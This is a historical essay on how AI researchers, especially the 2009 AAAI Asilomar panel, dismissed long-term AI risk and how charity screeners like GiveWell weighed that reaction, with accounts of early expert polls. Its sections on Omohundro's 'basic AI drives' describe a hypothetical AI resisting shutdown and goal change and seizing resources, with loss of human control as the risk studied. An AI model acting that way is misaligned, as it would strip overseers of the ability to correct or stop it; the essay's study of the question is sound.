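# AI Researchers' Dismissal of Long-Term Risk in the Late 2000s and Its Effect on Early Charity Assessments

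## AI, its critics and charity evaluation around 2008

Long-term risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI much more capable than today's causes a catastrophe for humanity, above all through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned that a machine able to think might think better than people do. He expected people to feel greatly humbled even if they could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks quotes this passage in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). In the 2000s a few writers developed the concern about such machines into a detailed argument and asked donors for money to act on it. Most AI researchers did not respond,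 and most of those who did thought the danger unlikely or too remote to matter. Donors and their advisers had to decide how much weight to give that reaction.

### AI research in 2008

AI research in 2008 mostly produced narrow tools, such as programs that filtered spam, ranked search results, transcribed speech or flagged suspicious card payments. Researchers relied heavily on statistical methods, which fitted a program's parameters to large numbers of examples instead of using hand-written rules. Some results were striking, such as the several robot cars that drove themselves around a mock town in November 2007, in a race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. But the software that steered those cars could do nothing else, and little mainstream work aimed at human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can do.

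AI researchers had become wary of that aim. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave AI its name, suggested that a small group could make significant advances in a single summer. Progress was far slower. The British government cut its support after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review in 1973, and American military funders reduced theirs in the same decade. In the late 1980s the market for expert systems (programs that encode specialists' knowledge as rules) collapsed. Researchers call these slumps "AI winters". Years later a machine-learning researcher told MIT Technology Review that AI had long been "a disappointment", and that "artificial stupidity" might have been a better name for it.

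Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a self-taught AI theorist, drew a different lesson from AI's broken promises. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter drafted that year and published by Oxford University Press in a 2008 volume on global catastrophes, he argues that hard problems alone don't give a field a bad reputation. Building a star from hydrogen is beyond anyone's ability, but astronomers aren't known for promising to do it. He attributes AI researchers' bad reputation to how easily people believe they understand AI when they do not. If researchers could be that wrong about whether a program would be intelligent, they could be as wrong about whether it would be safe. The broken promises therefore supported distrust both of people who forecast powerful machines and of those who felt sure such machines would be safe.

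A small community still pursued human-level AI, under the name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). It held its first conference at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and the proceedings included one of that year's two main papers on long-term risk. Researchers in speech or vision had no professional reason to read those proceedings.

### From intelligence explosion to loss of control

The case for long-term risk joins a claim about how capable machines could become to a claim about what very capable machines would do.

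In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". His abstract opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

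The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, later set the reasoning out as premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, within centuries.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Within decades of that, there will be superintelligence: AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

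Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will to continue, or active prevention. Good's reasoning supports the last step. The first needs separate support, and Chalmers offers some by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also concedes that the whole argument assumes intelligence can be measured and compared across systems, which a critic may deny.

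A critic can also accept every step and doubt the speed. On this question Yudkowsky borrowed an analogy from nuclear physics. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that one improvement makes possible. While *k* is below 1, a single improvement leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting itself, and then the process dies out. At *k* = 0.9994 that total is about 1,700. At *k* = 1.0006 the expected total has no limit. Because a tiny change in *k* separates a process that dies out from one that can grow without limit, slow progress in AI research to date would be poor evidence that progress must stay slow. But nobody in 2008 could measure *k* for AI, or show that it would stay above 1 as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that diminishing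 returns work against rapid improvement and argue only that several factors favour speed, such as a surplus of cheap hardware on which to run many copies of the first capable program. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this point at length online, with Hanson as the sceptic.

Yudkowsky himself stressed that a superintelligent machine need not be harmful. People who argue that such a machine would wipe out humanity because it could are ignoring its motives, as are people who argue that it would cure every disease because it could. He compared this to concluding that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city, and called the mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake.

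The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave a reason to expect harm without any hostile motive. He presented it at the Memphis conference in ten minutes, and the transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), takes as its example a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Omohundro assumes that a sufficiently advanced system will come to choose actions by their expected utility, the standard measure in economics:

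$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P* is the probability of each outcome given the action, and *U* is the value the system's goal assigns to it. Let *U* count games of good chess. An action that ends with the robot switched off leads to no more games, so the robot will rank it below almost any action that keeps the power on. Replacing the robot's goal would also mean fewer games, and the robot judges that change by its present goal, so it will resist. More computing time, energy and matter would allow more and better games. Acquiring them therefore scores well whoever owned them before, since nothing in the calculation refers to people or protects them.

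Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He listed some exceptions, which he thought marginal. A system might have a goal about its own goal, for instance, or might adopt a taste for retaliation because an opponent who can see that taste will leave it alone. He also argued that a system able to rewrite itself would come to maximise expected utility, because it has reason to remove flaws such as circular preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel.

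If both claims hold, the outcome depends on the goal that people give the machine, and goals are hard to write down. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 that engineers have machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and gestures, then build that recognition in as the machines' basic value. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful machine might satisfy such a value by covering the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so its makers would see nothing wrong. By the time they noticed a problem and tried to correct it, correction would count as a loss under the machine's goal.

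Critics disputed Omohundro's claim that a chess-playing system would resist being switched off. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of chess positions that it searches. That is true of every chess program that existed in 2008, since a plug in a wall was not among those positions. Omohundro's conclusion, however, covers only systems with some ability to model the effects of their actions in the world. The two sides disagree about whether people would build systems with both that ability and open-ended goals. In 2008 there was no such system to examine and the argument was informal, so a technically minded sceptic had no experiment to repeat and no theorem to check. The formal model of the drives that Omohundro later recommended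 to readers, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, came years afterwards.

### Advocates, futurists and films

Two small organisations pressed the case. The Singularity Institute, a Californian charity founded in 2000 and since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, employed Yudkowsky and worked towards what he called "Friendly AI", AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it improves itself. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, studied AI among other threats to human survival and gave the subject a place at a university. Yudkowsky reported that, as of January 2006, he could find no major works on the topic to cite. Chalmers found that the discussion had taken place largely on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops, and he guessed that its "highly speculative flavour"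 had put academics off. An invitation to the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2009 prompted Chalmers himself to write on the subject.

Most people encountered the argument under the word "singularity" rather than in the form given above. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had introduced the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made it famous with a bestseller in 2005. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by about 2030 and welcomed it as a source of wealth and much longer lives. Some singularity writers also extrapolated from hardware alone. If computers double in speed every two years, and machines then take over designing them, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4). Chalmers calls this the "speed explosion" and notes that it is logically independent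 of Good's argument, since machines could get faster without getting smarter, or the reverse. To people outside these circles, the two arguments looked like a single prophecy that gave a specific date.

Films added the idea of malicious machines. Good had advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose computer HAL kills its crew, and by 2009 journalists routinely discussed the films and the theory together. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) quotes a New York Times report by John Markoff that mentions Good, Vinge, "movies and literature", the worried software engineer Bill Joy and the delighted Kurzweil within a few sentences.

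The Singularity Institute tried to separate itself from dated predictions and science fiction. Yudkowsky and colleagues say at the start of their 2010 paper that they do not know when an intelligence explosion will happen. They assign "robot rebellion" to science fiction and describe a danger from machines that are indifferent to people and have other uses for the resources people need. But the institute had "singularity" in its name and had Kurzweil speak at its summits, and in 1996 Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, in an article he later marked as obsolete. A busy researcher could dismiss Kurzweil's dates and HAL's motives, both with good reason, and believe that this dealt with the whole subject, even though Omohundro's chess robot argument depends on neither.

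### What a cause screener does

A cause screener is a person or organisation that briefly compares problems to decide which deserve deeper study or money. The candidates might include malaria, prison reform and asteroid impacts. The screener cannot master the science of each, so it asks a few standard questions. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, gives the criteria as importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few others are working on the problem) and tractability (how far extra effort would help). *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that grew out of this work, covers what a philanthropist could fund and who else is already active, among other things.

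Asking experts is the quickest way to get a first idea of whether a problem is important. Judging the argument for an intelligence explosion oneself takes weeks of reading and some confidence in one's own judgement, whereas asking a few professors what they think takes an afternoon. This shortcut works for most causes because the experts have studied the question. Malaria researchers, for example, know whether bed nets save lives. It was a poor fit for AI risk, which few experts had studied. When hardly any experts work on a problem, it scores well on neglectedness, but their absence also suggests that it may not be a problem.

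Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence that their programmes work, and Karnofsky first encountered the idea of AI risk that year. By June 2010, people had asked GiveWell "several times" for its view of the Singularity Institute, according to its blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010). One commenter replied that the problem did not suit GiveWell's standard methodology, and Karnofsky agreed. He most wanted to know why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned.

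### Four things "dismissal" can mean

The answer depends on what the unconcerned experts believed, and "dismissal" can stand for at least four different beliefs.

Many researchers held that human-level AI was far off. They had the best claim to authority on this question, since they knew how little their programs could do, and the advocates' record was poor. Good, for example, had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. But the belief that human-level AI is far off is a weaker reason to dismiss long-term risk than it seems. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, yet he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at more than one half and thought even a small chance of an intelligence explosion was worth preparing for.

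A researcher might instead believe that human-level AI would not be dangerous, whenever it came. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would naturally tend towards ethical behaviour. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls listeners who stood up, red in the face, to object that economics does not describe intelligence, or that only evolved creatures have drives. Expertise in building narrow tools helps only a little in settling this dispute, which is about how goal-directed systems behave when they are far more capable than anything yet built.

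A person can also accept that AI is dangerous and still believe that *nothing useful can be done yet*. Yudkowsky often heard that nobody needed to worry about making AI friendly until AI existed. This belief matters most to a donor, because money cannot reduce a risk that no one knows how to reduce. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that it will get easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI comes nearer. But they proposed funding work whose benefits would compound in the meantime, such as the theory of programs that rewrite themselves while keeping their goals.

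Last, a researcher might feel that *the subject is not worth a scientist's time*. There were no data and few respectable places to publish, and people associated the subject with robots in films. A researcher can avoid a subject for a whole career for such reasons without forming any view on whether the danger is real. Karnofsky was already aware of this attitude in 2010, when he called it a shame that many people "laugh off" discussion of AI's risks and benefits.

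AI researchers could dismiss long-term risk for different reasons, and in 2008 nobody had asked them as a group to explain theirs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, made the first organised attempt to ask when it gathered a panel at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) records the event.

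## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened the AAAI panel in 2008 while president of the society, and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. He was responding to public talk rather than to a research result. He told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that AI researchers would sooner or later have had to make some statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. In the same interview he said technologists were "replacing religion", and compared their ideas to the Rapture, when some Christians expect believers to rise to heaven. Despite this opinion of the singularity writers, Horvitz thought computer scientists owed the public a response.

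### How the panel worked

In its terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including machines that equal or surpass human intelligence. It also asked the members to respond to concerns about losing control of such machines, consider whether research needed guidelines, and address the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. AAAI cited Good, Vinge, Isaac Asimov's robot stories and popular films as background. It did not mention Omohundro's paper or Yudkowsky's chapter, though both had appeared by the end of 2008.

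The members divided into three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the subgroup on pace, concerns, control and guidelines, which dealt with long-term risk. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California led the one on disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University led the one on ethical and legal challenges. *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), an article in New Scientist, reports that the members started talking by telephone in mid-2008. They continued by phone and email for several months and met at the Asilomar conference centre on the weekend of 21–22 February 2009. AAAI's photograph of the attendees shows 19 of the 25 members. They also had to cover privacy, criminal software, weapons and legal liability that weekend, so they probably spent a few hours on loss of control.

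On 15 July the chairs and six members presented highlights at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. The programme entry, IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), allots them one hour. The six members included Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, who had led the discussion of long-term risk.

The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), came out in August. It covers the whole study in a few pages and the subgroup on long-term risk in fewer than 500 words.

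### Who took part and who did not

AAAI lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. Horvitz and Selman call them leading AI researchers, which is a fair description of a group that included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Manuela Veloso. The chairs do not explain in the interim report how they chose the participants.

Nobody who had argued publicly for the risk took part. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro do not appear among the names, nor does anyone else from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Wallach and Allen (2009) remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended either. They had just published a book on machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave morally. Campbell described the panel as a mixture of AI scientists, roboticists,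 and ethical and legal scholars. But the chairs called it a group of computer scientists and recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, which suggests that the panel had few of them.

The panel did include at least one person who took an intelligence explosion seriously, and he led the relevant subgroup. In July 2009 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in the blog post *The Singularity* (2009), described a conversation with McAllester, who would not commit to a date but thought that computers could out-think people within a couple of decades and would certainly do so eventually. McAllester expected people to be able to converse easily with computers first. After that would come an "AI Chain Reaction", his name for Good's intelligence explosion. (Fortnow disagreed, because he believes that people think in ways computers never can.)

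McAllester later told a correspondent that many members had supported the report's sceptical wording. He himself would not dismiss an intelligence explosion in the next few decades, and he was trying as hard as he could to bring one about. His dissent shows that the panel was not unanimous, but he was enthusiastic about an explosion, so his presence did not give the panel a member who would argue that it was dangerous.

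### Scepticism about an explosion and about loss of control

McAllester's subgroup began by observing that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the opportunities and problems of ordinary AI applications. Its members took Kurzweil as the representative of the utopian view but named no author for the catastrophic one, which they attributed only to people whose fears novels and films had fed. They did review earlier writing on an intelligence explosion, but Horvitz and Selman don't identify it.

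In one sentence, Horvitz and Selman report the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". Doubting an explosion is not enough to justify doubting loss of control, because a system like Omohundro's chess robot could resist being switched off without ever redesigning itself. Horvitz and Selman give no separate reason for the panel's doubts about loss of control.

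Despite the panel's scepticism, members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Verifying a system means establishing, by proof or systematic checking, that it stays within limits its designers have specified. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and to distinguish the forms it might take. They expected this technical work to clarify how likely each form was and what risks it carried.

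Yet the group also recommended telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and sharing the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort". This fits badly with the request for a definition. If researchers had not yet defined an intelligence explosion or done the work that would show how likely one was, the panel was poorly placed to call it unlikely. A defender of the panel could reply that scientists may doubt a vague claim and leave its proponents to make it precise. That is reasonable, but people who ask whether they are safe want a reason, so reassuring them takes more than doubt about a vague claim.

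Campbell reports that panel members told the IJCAI audience they unanimously considered human-level AI possible in principle. Campbell explains the term as a system capable of expertise across a range of domains. Their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the foreseeable future, because no current project could lead to self-improving systems. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University pointed out that much AI research aimed at narrow systems, which he called "idiot-savants". "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," he said.

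The lack of projects was a good reason to expect no explosion in the next few years, but it has little bearing on 2050, since new projects could start by then. The range of estimates also gives little support to any collective confidence that the problem was remote. Someone on the panel thought that human-level AI might be 20 years off, or around 2029.

### Malware, explanation and liability

The interim report describes the work of Tambe's subgroup as a review of shorter-term challenges, although the subgroup was named for disruptive advances and their timing. Its members recommended using AI to protect privacy, making it easier for automated systems to hand over to human operators, and building machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. They also discussed the threat from criminals and hostile governments. Future malware (hostile software such as viruses and worms)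 might study a person for a long time, reason about what it had learned, and then secretly do expensive damage. Campbell gives the panel's example of a smartphone virus that monitors the owner's messages, voice, diary and bank details until it can impersonate that person with little help from the thieves. Mitchell, of Carnegie Mellon University, had no doubt that organised crime could do this: "If we could do it, they could."

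Waltz's subgroup asked who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake that nobody foresaw, for instance in choosing a medical treatment or a military target. It also considered machines that imitate feelings they do not have. Horvitz had recently demonstrated one, a voice system that questions patients about their symptoms. According to The New York Times, when a mother reported that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that.

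The panel's advice on malware differed from its advice on loss of control. Horvitz and Selman knew of no criminals who were using AI to write malware, yet they recommended investing in defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". So the panel did not think that a danger had to materialise before it deserved money. But the members believed they could write the malware themselves, while nobody knew how to build a machine that might escape human control. Much of the difference in their advice therefore came from whether they could picture a mechanism, and the people who had spent years describing one for loss of control did not take part.

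### How much weight the report can bear

The interim report is good evidence that most of the panel were unworried. Twenty-five prominent researchers had several months to think about long-term risk, some of them read about it, and at the end they were generally comfortable. Campbell, The New York Times and the chairs all report this.

The panel's report is much weaker evidence of how confident its members were. Horvitz and Selman give no probabilities, vote or dates, even though AAAI had asked about timing. "Overall skepticism" could describe 24 doubters and McAllester, or 15 doubters and 10 people who were unsure. "Low likelihood" is equally vague. Suppose one member put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in a million. Both could have accepted the phrase, but a donor who multiplies probability by the stakes would get answers that differ by a factor of 50,000. Loss of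 control would be one of the most serious problems in the world at 1 in 20, whereas at 1 in a million it might still interest a few specialists but most donors would choose other causes.

The report also contains very little that an outsider could check. Someone screening causes who reads that bed nets save lives can look up the trials. To be checkable in the same way, the report would have to list the steps in the case for long-term risk and give the panel's reason for rejecting at least one of them. The chairs evidently believed that a rationale existed, since they passed on the suggestion that scientists should share it, but they did not set it out.

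### The comparison with 1975

The panel met at Asilomar, where more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers had gathered in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the new technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had already halted certain experiments because they feared biological hazards, and the conference led to guidelines under which experiments could continue. Horvitz and Selman say they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but they acknowledge the symbolism. They hoped to write a report as crisp and as easy for the public to read as the biologists'.

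They saw no further resemblance. The biologists had needed to respond urgently to rapid developments, in the middle of a moratorium, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The contrast is real, because the biologists could already perform the experiments that worried them. But in 1975 the harms were still conjectural and, as Campbell notes, practical applications such as genetically modified crops did not yet exist, so the biologists were acting on what they expected their technique to make possible.

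Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, contrasted the two meetings on other grounds. The DNA experiments had posed immediate risks to the researchers and the population, and physical containment had dealt with much of the danger. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying techniques, such as face recognition. His argument concerns remedies and would hold even if the danger were close. The 2009 Times article had raised the possibility of doing some AI research in high-security laboratories, as biologists do, but the interim report does not take up the idea.

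The remark about disappointing progress is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers who have been far too optimistic can overcorrect. By the time Selman wrote his slides, for example, machine perception had finally begun to work, largely because of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He notes that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

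Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, drew a different lesson from it. He told the Times that scientists should engage the public before opinions harden. Opinions had already hardened over genetically modified food, he said, and people now "talk right past each other". The AAAI panel agreed that scientists should engage the public, but on long-term risk it proposed to explain to outsiders why scientists were comfortable, with no plan to hear from people who were uneasy.

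### No final report

Horvitz and Selman called their text an interim report because the final one had "not yet been issued". The final report probably never appeared. Springer reprinted the text in a 2012 book of essays on the singularity as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, and the reprint's abstract still contains the same sentence. AAAI's page about the panel, which has a copyright date of 2026, offers the chairs' report and the slides from the IJCAI session, but no later document by the panel. Microsoft's list of publications includes Horvitz and Selman's *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features*, but the one-line description mentions only highlights of the study.

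In early 2014 Horvitz followed up the AAAI study by proposing to Stanford University a programme that would study AI's effects on society for a century, with a new report every five years. In his founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explains that the AAAI study had raised many issues that would not be easy to address in a single setting. He lists loss of control among the topics and asks whether such outcomes are possible and how they might come about. He writes that anxieties need an answer "even if they are unwarranted", and that research could supply one by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. Some panel members had requested something similar in 2009, but with the assurance that such outcomes were unlikely.

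### "Unlikely" and "distant"

Without a final report, people relied on the interim report or on memory for the panel's conclusions, and recollections differ. In his slides, Selman describes a general sentiment that developments in AI required careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". He adds that the warnings had come from outside AI and that members felt they were too alarmist.

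According to GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley who had not been on the panel, said that the panel's primary conclusion was that the technology was "too far in the future" to be of present concern. This is a second-hand summary in an interviewer's words, but it came from one of the best-known researchers in the field, and GiveWell was trying to find out what experts thought.

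Panel member Barbara Grosz of Harvard gave yet another account in slides for a 2015 conference session. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz 2015) lists among the panel's findings "differences of opinion within AI community" about disruption and loss of control, and the possibility of technical surprises, with deep learning as the example. The interim report mentions neither disagreement over loss of control nor deep learning. Grosz may have been drawing on discussions that the chairs left out, or hindsight may have influenced her list.

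The panel may have found loss of control unlikely, not urgent, or too distant to matter, or it may have been divided. A donor should respond differently to each of these conclusions. For example, one researcher might expect no human-level AI before 2150 but think it will be very dangerous when it arrives. Another might expect it by 2040 and put the chance of losing control of it at 1 in 10,000. Both would have said in 2009 that there was no urgency. If the first researcher is right, the problem is still important, and the donor has to ask whether work done now would still be useful in a century. A donor who agrees with the second can give to another cause, such as fighting malaria. A burst of progress in AI would give the first researcher a reason to start worrying at once, but not the second.

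The accounts from 2009 do not settle which view prevailed. The interim report describes the likelihood as low without giving a time period. The reason Campbell records, that no project existed that could lead to self-improving systems, is about timing. The simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is to suppose that most members meant "unlikely in any future we can foresee". On that reading, Russell's summary is roughly right, and the chairs' wording made a judgement about the coming decades sound like a judgement about the danger itself.

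### Press coverage and readers

The New York Times reported on the panel on 25 July 2009, before the interim report existed, under a headline about scientists' worries. The article opens with a group of computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, who are debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. Further down, the same scientists agree that they are a long way from HAL and generally discount the possibility of "highly centralized superintelligences". They worried instead about robots that kill autonomously, criminals with AI tools, and jobs. Mitchell told the paper that the Asilomar meeting had changed his thinking and made him want to speak out about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others collect. Fortnow thought that the article read a bit like bad science fiction.

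Campbell's article in New Scientist, published two days later, also begins with leading researchers concerned enough to discuss the risks, then reports that most of them doubted the largest one. Someone who read only the headlines would have concluded that AI experts feared for the future, although the August report gave the impression that they felt comfortable.

Few people read the August report. Late in 2009 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it in the comments on Less Wrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started that year. Hanson asked why Yudkowsky felt free to disagree with such distinguished researchers. Yudkowsky answered that the report listed no arguments and that he suspected a snap judgement. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had not asked the panel for its reasons, and had not written up his own concisely for academic journals. Yudkowsky was right that the report listed no arguments.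 Hanson also had a point, although Yudkowsky could at least offer his Oxford chapter.

Even on Less Wrong, the report then went unnoticed for nine months. In May 2010 another reader posted extracts from it as news, commenting "Don't know how we missed this when it happened". The reader had found it through a different website and had seen nothing from the panel that justified its position. Less Wrong probably had more readers interested in AI risk than any other site, and if they could miss the report, a charity evaluator with only an afternoon for research could too.

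The report eventually drew some replies. Hibbard, whose plan for machines that value human happiness had been criticised by Yudkowsky, objected to its soothing tone in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), but conceded that people may not have to fear losing control of machines. He worried instead that very intelligent machines will serve their owners and leave everyone else unemployed, under surveillance or at the mercy of a dictator's robot army. Hanson cited the report as an authority against alarmism when he debated Yudkowsky in person in June 2011, according to a listener's notes in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011).

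Two more replies accompany the 2012 reprint. The machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel reads the report as a product of the field's disappointment. He argues that researchers who have waited decades for a breakthrough naturally confine themselves to the narrow systems they have, although a breakthrough may not be far off. He mentions deep learning as a promising direction and warns that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, whose writings AAAI cited when it set up the panel, is far more relaxed. He agrees with several of the panel's points and adds that the singularity differs from a problem like climate change because more and more people will work on it as time passes, "mostly for happy reasons", and that nobody needs to plead alone for help.

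## Polls of researchers before 2014

The chairs of the AAAI panel published no vote and no probabilities, so polls are needed to judge how widely AI researchers shared the panel's scepticism. Few polls exist, and although most pollsters asked about danger, they often asked only at specialist conferences. The answers are therefore better evidence of whether AI researchers thought human-level AI was far off than of whether they thought it would be dangerous. Before 2010, AI researchers outside the small AGI community had answered a question about danger in only one known poll, conducted in 1972.

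### Takeover in 1972, timing in 2006

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who ran the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, summarised the opinions of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed "intelligence at adult human level". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the figures behind Michie's graph as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to 62, so they are probably head counts, with five people not answering. If so, 44 of the 62 expected to wait about fifty years or longer. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that these estimates don't seem especially optimistic, although early AI predictions are notorious for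 optimism.

Michie also reports how respondents rated the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half called it "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Nearly half therefore saw a serious risk, a very different result from the panel's "overall comfort" in 2009.

This poll supports only limited conclusions. Michie does not say how many of the 67 answered, and people who thought the question silly may have skipped it. "Ultimate" sets no deadline, so a respondent could call the risk substantial but not expect it for three centuries. If the three answers Michie mentions were the only choices, a researcher who put the risk at 2% had to pick between "negligible" and "substantial". According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, part of a research project that collects AI forecasts, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll.

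Still, some researchers in the field shared the worry. In June 1972 ten researchers, including Michie and John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", met at Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Michie reports that they were concerned city dwellers might come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control, and that they proposed remedies such as auditing procedures for programs. Powell (2023) finds that participants predicted risks but put off any action until machines were more capable, and argues that their claim that it was "too early" was disingenuous.

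Grace knew of no other survey about human-level AI from the next three decades. In July 2006, Dartmouth College held the AI@50 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of its summer workshop on AI. The audience voted by wireless handset on 39 multiple-choice questions over three days. One was about when machines would first "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted on it, 50 chose more than fifty years, 50 chose never, and 23 chose a date within fifty years.

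Of the polls from the 2000s, the AI@50 poll most strongly supports the belief that human-level AI was remote. But the audience included graduate students whose places DARPA had funded, as well as many prominent researchers. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who later worked for GiveWell, cautioned that many voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

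Another vote from the same day gives some support to the doubt about wording. Voters estimated when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of 110 voters, 51 (46%) chose a date within fifty years and only 15 (14%) said never. Knowing enough to build something is an easier milestone than building it, but it is still odd that 41% of voters ruled out a machine with every aspect of human intelligence while so few ruled out the knowledge needed to simulate thought. The phrase "every other aspect" probably led some people to rule out the machine.

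Müller and Bostrom got these results from the organisers, who had not published them, and printed three of the questions, none of which is about danger. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quoted the two 41% figures in February 2010.

### Enthusiasts and risk specialists, 2007–2009

In August 2007 Bruce Klein, an entrepreneur connected with the Singularity Institute, asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" and received 888 answers. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, place the median between 2030 and 2050 and describe the respondents as mostly AI optimists. The poll is weak evidence of researchers' views because its respondents were whoever found the page and chose to answer.

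The following summer, the Future of Humanity Institute asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100 (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). For superintelligent AI, the median was 10% for at least a million deaths, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for human extinction. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology also got 5% for extinction, and no other threat on the list got more. Natural pandemics got 0.05%, and nuclear war got 1%, down from 10% for at least a billion deaths. The median for AI was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that respondents expected an AI disaster on that scale to leave no survivors.

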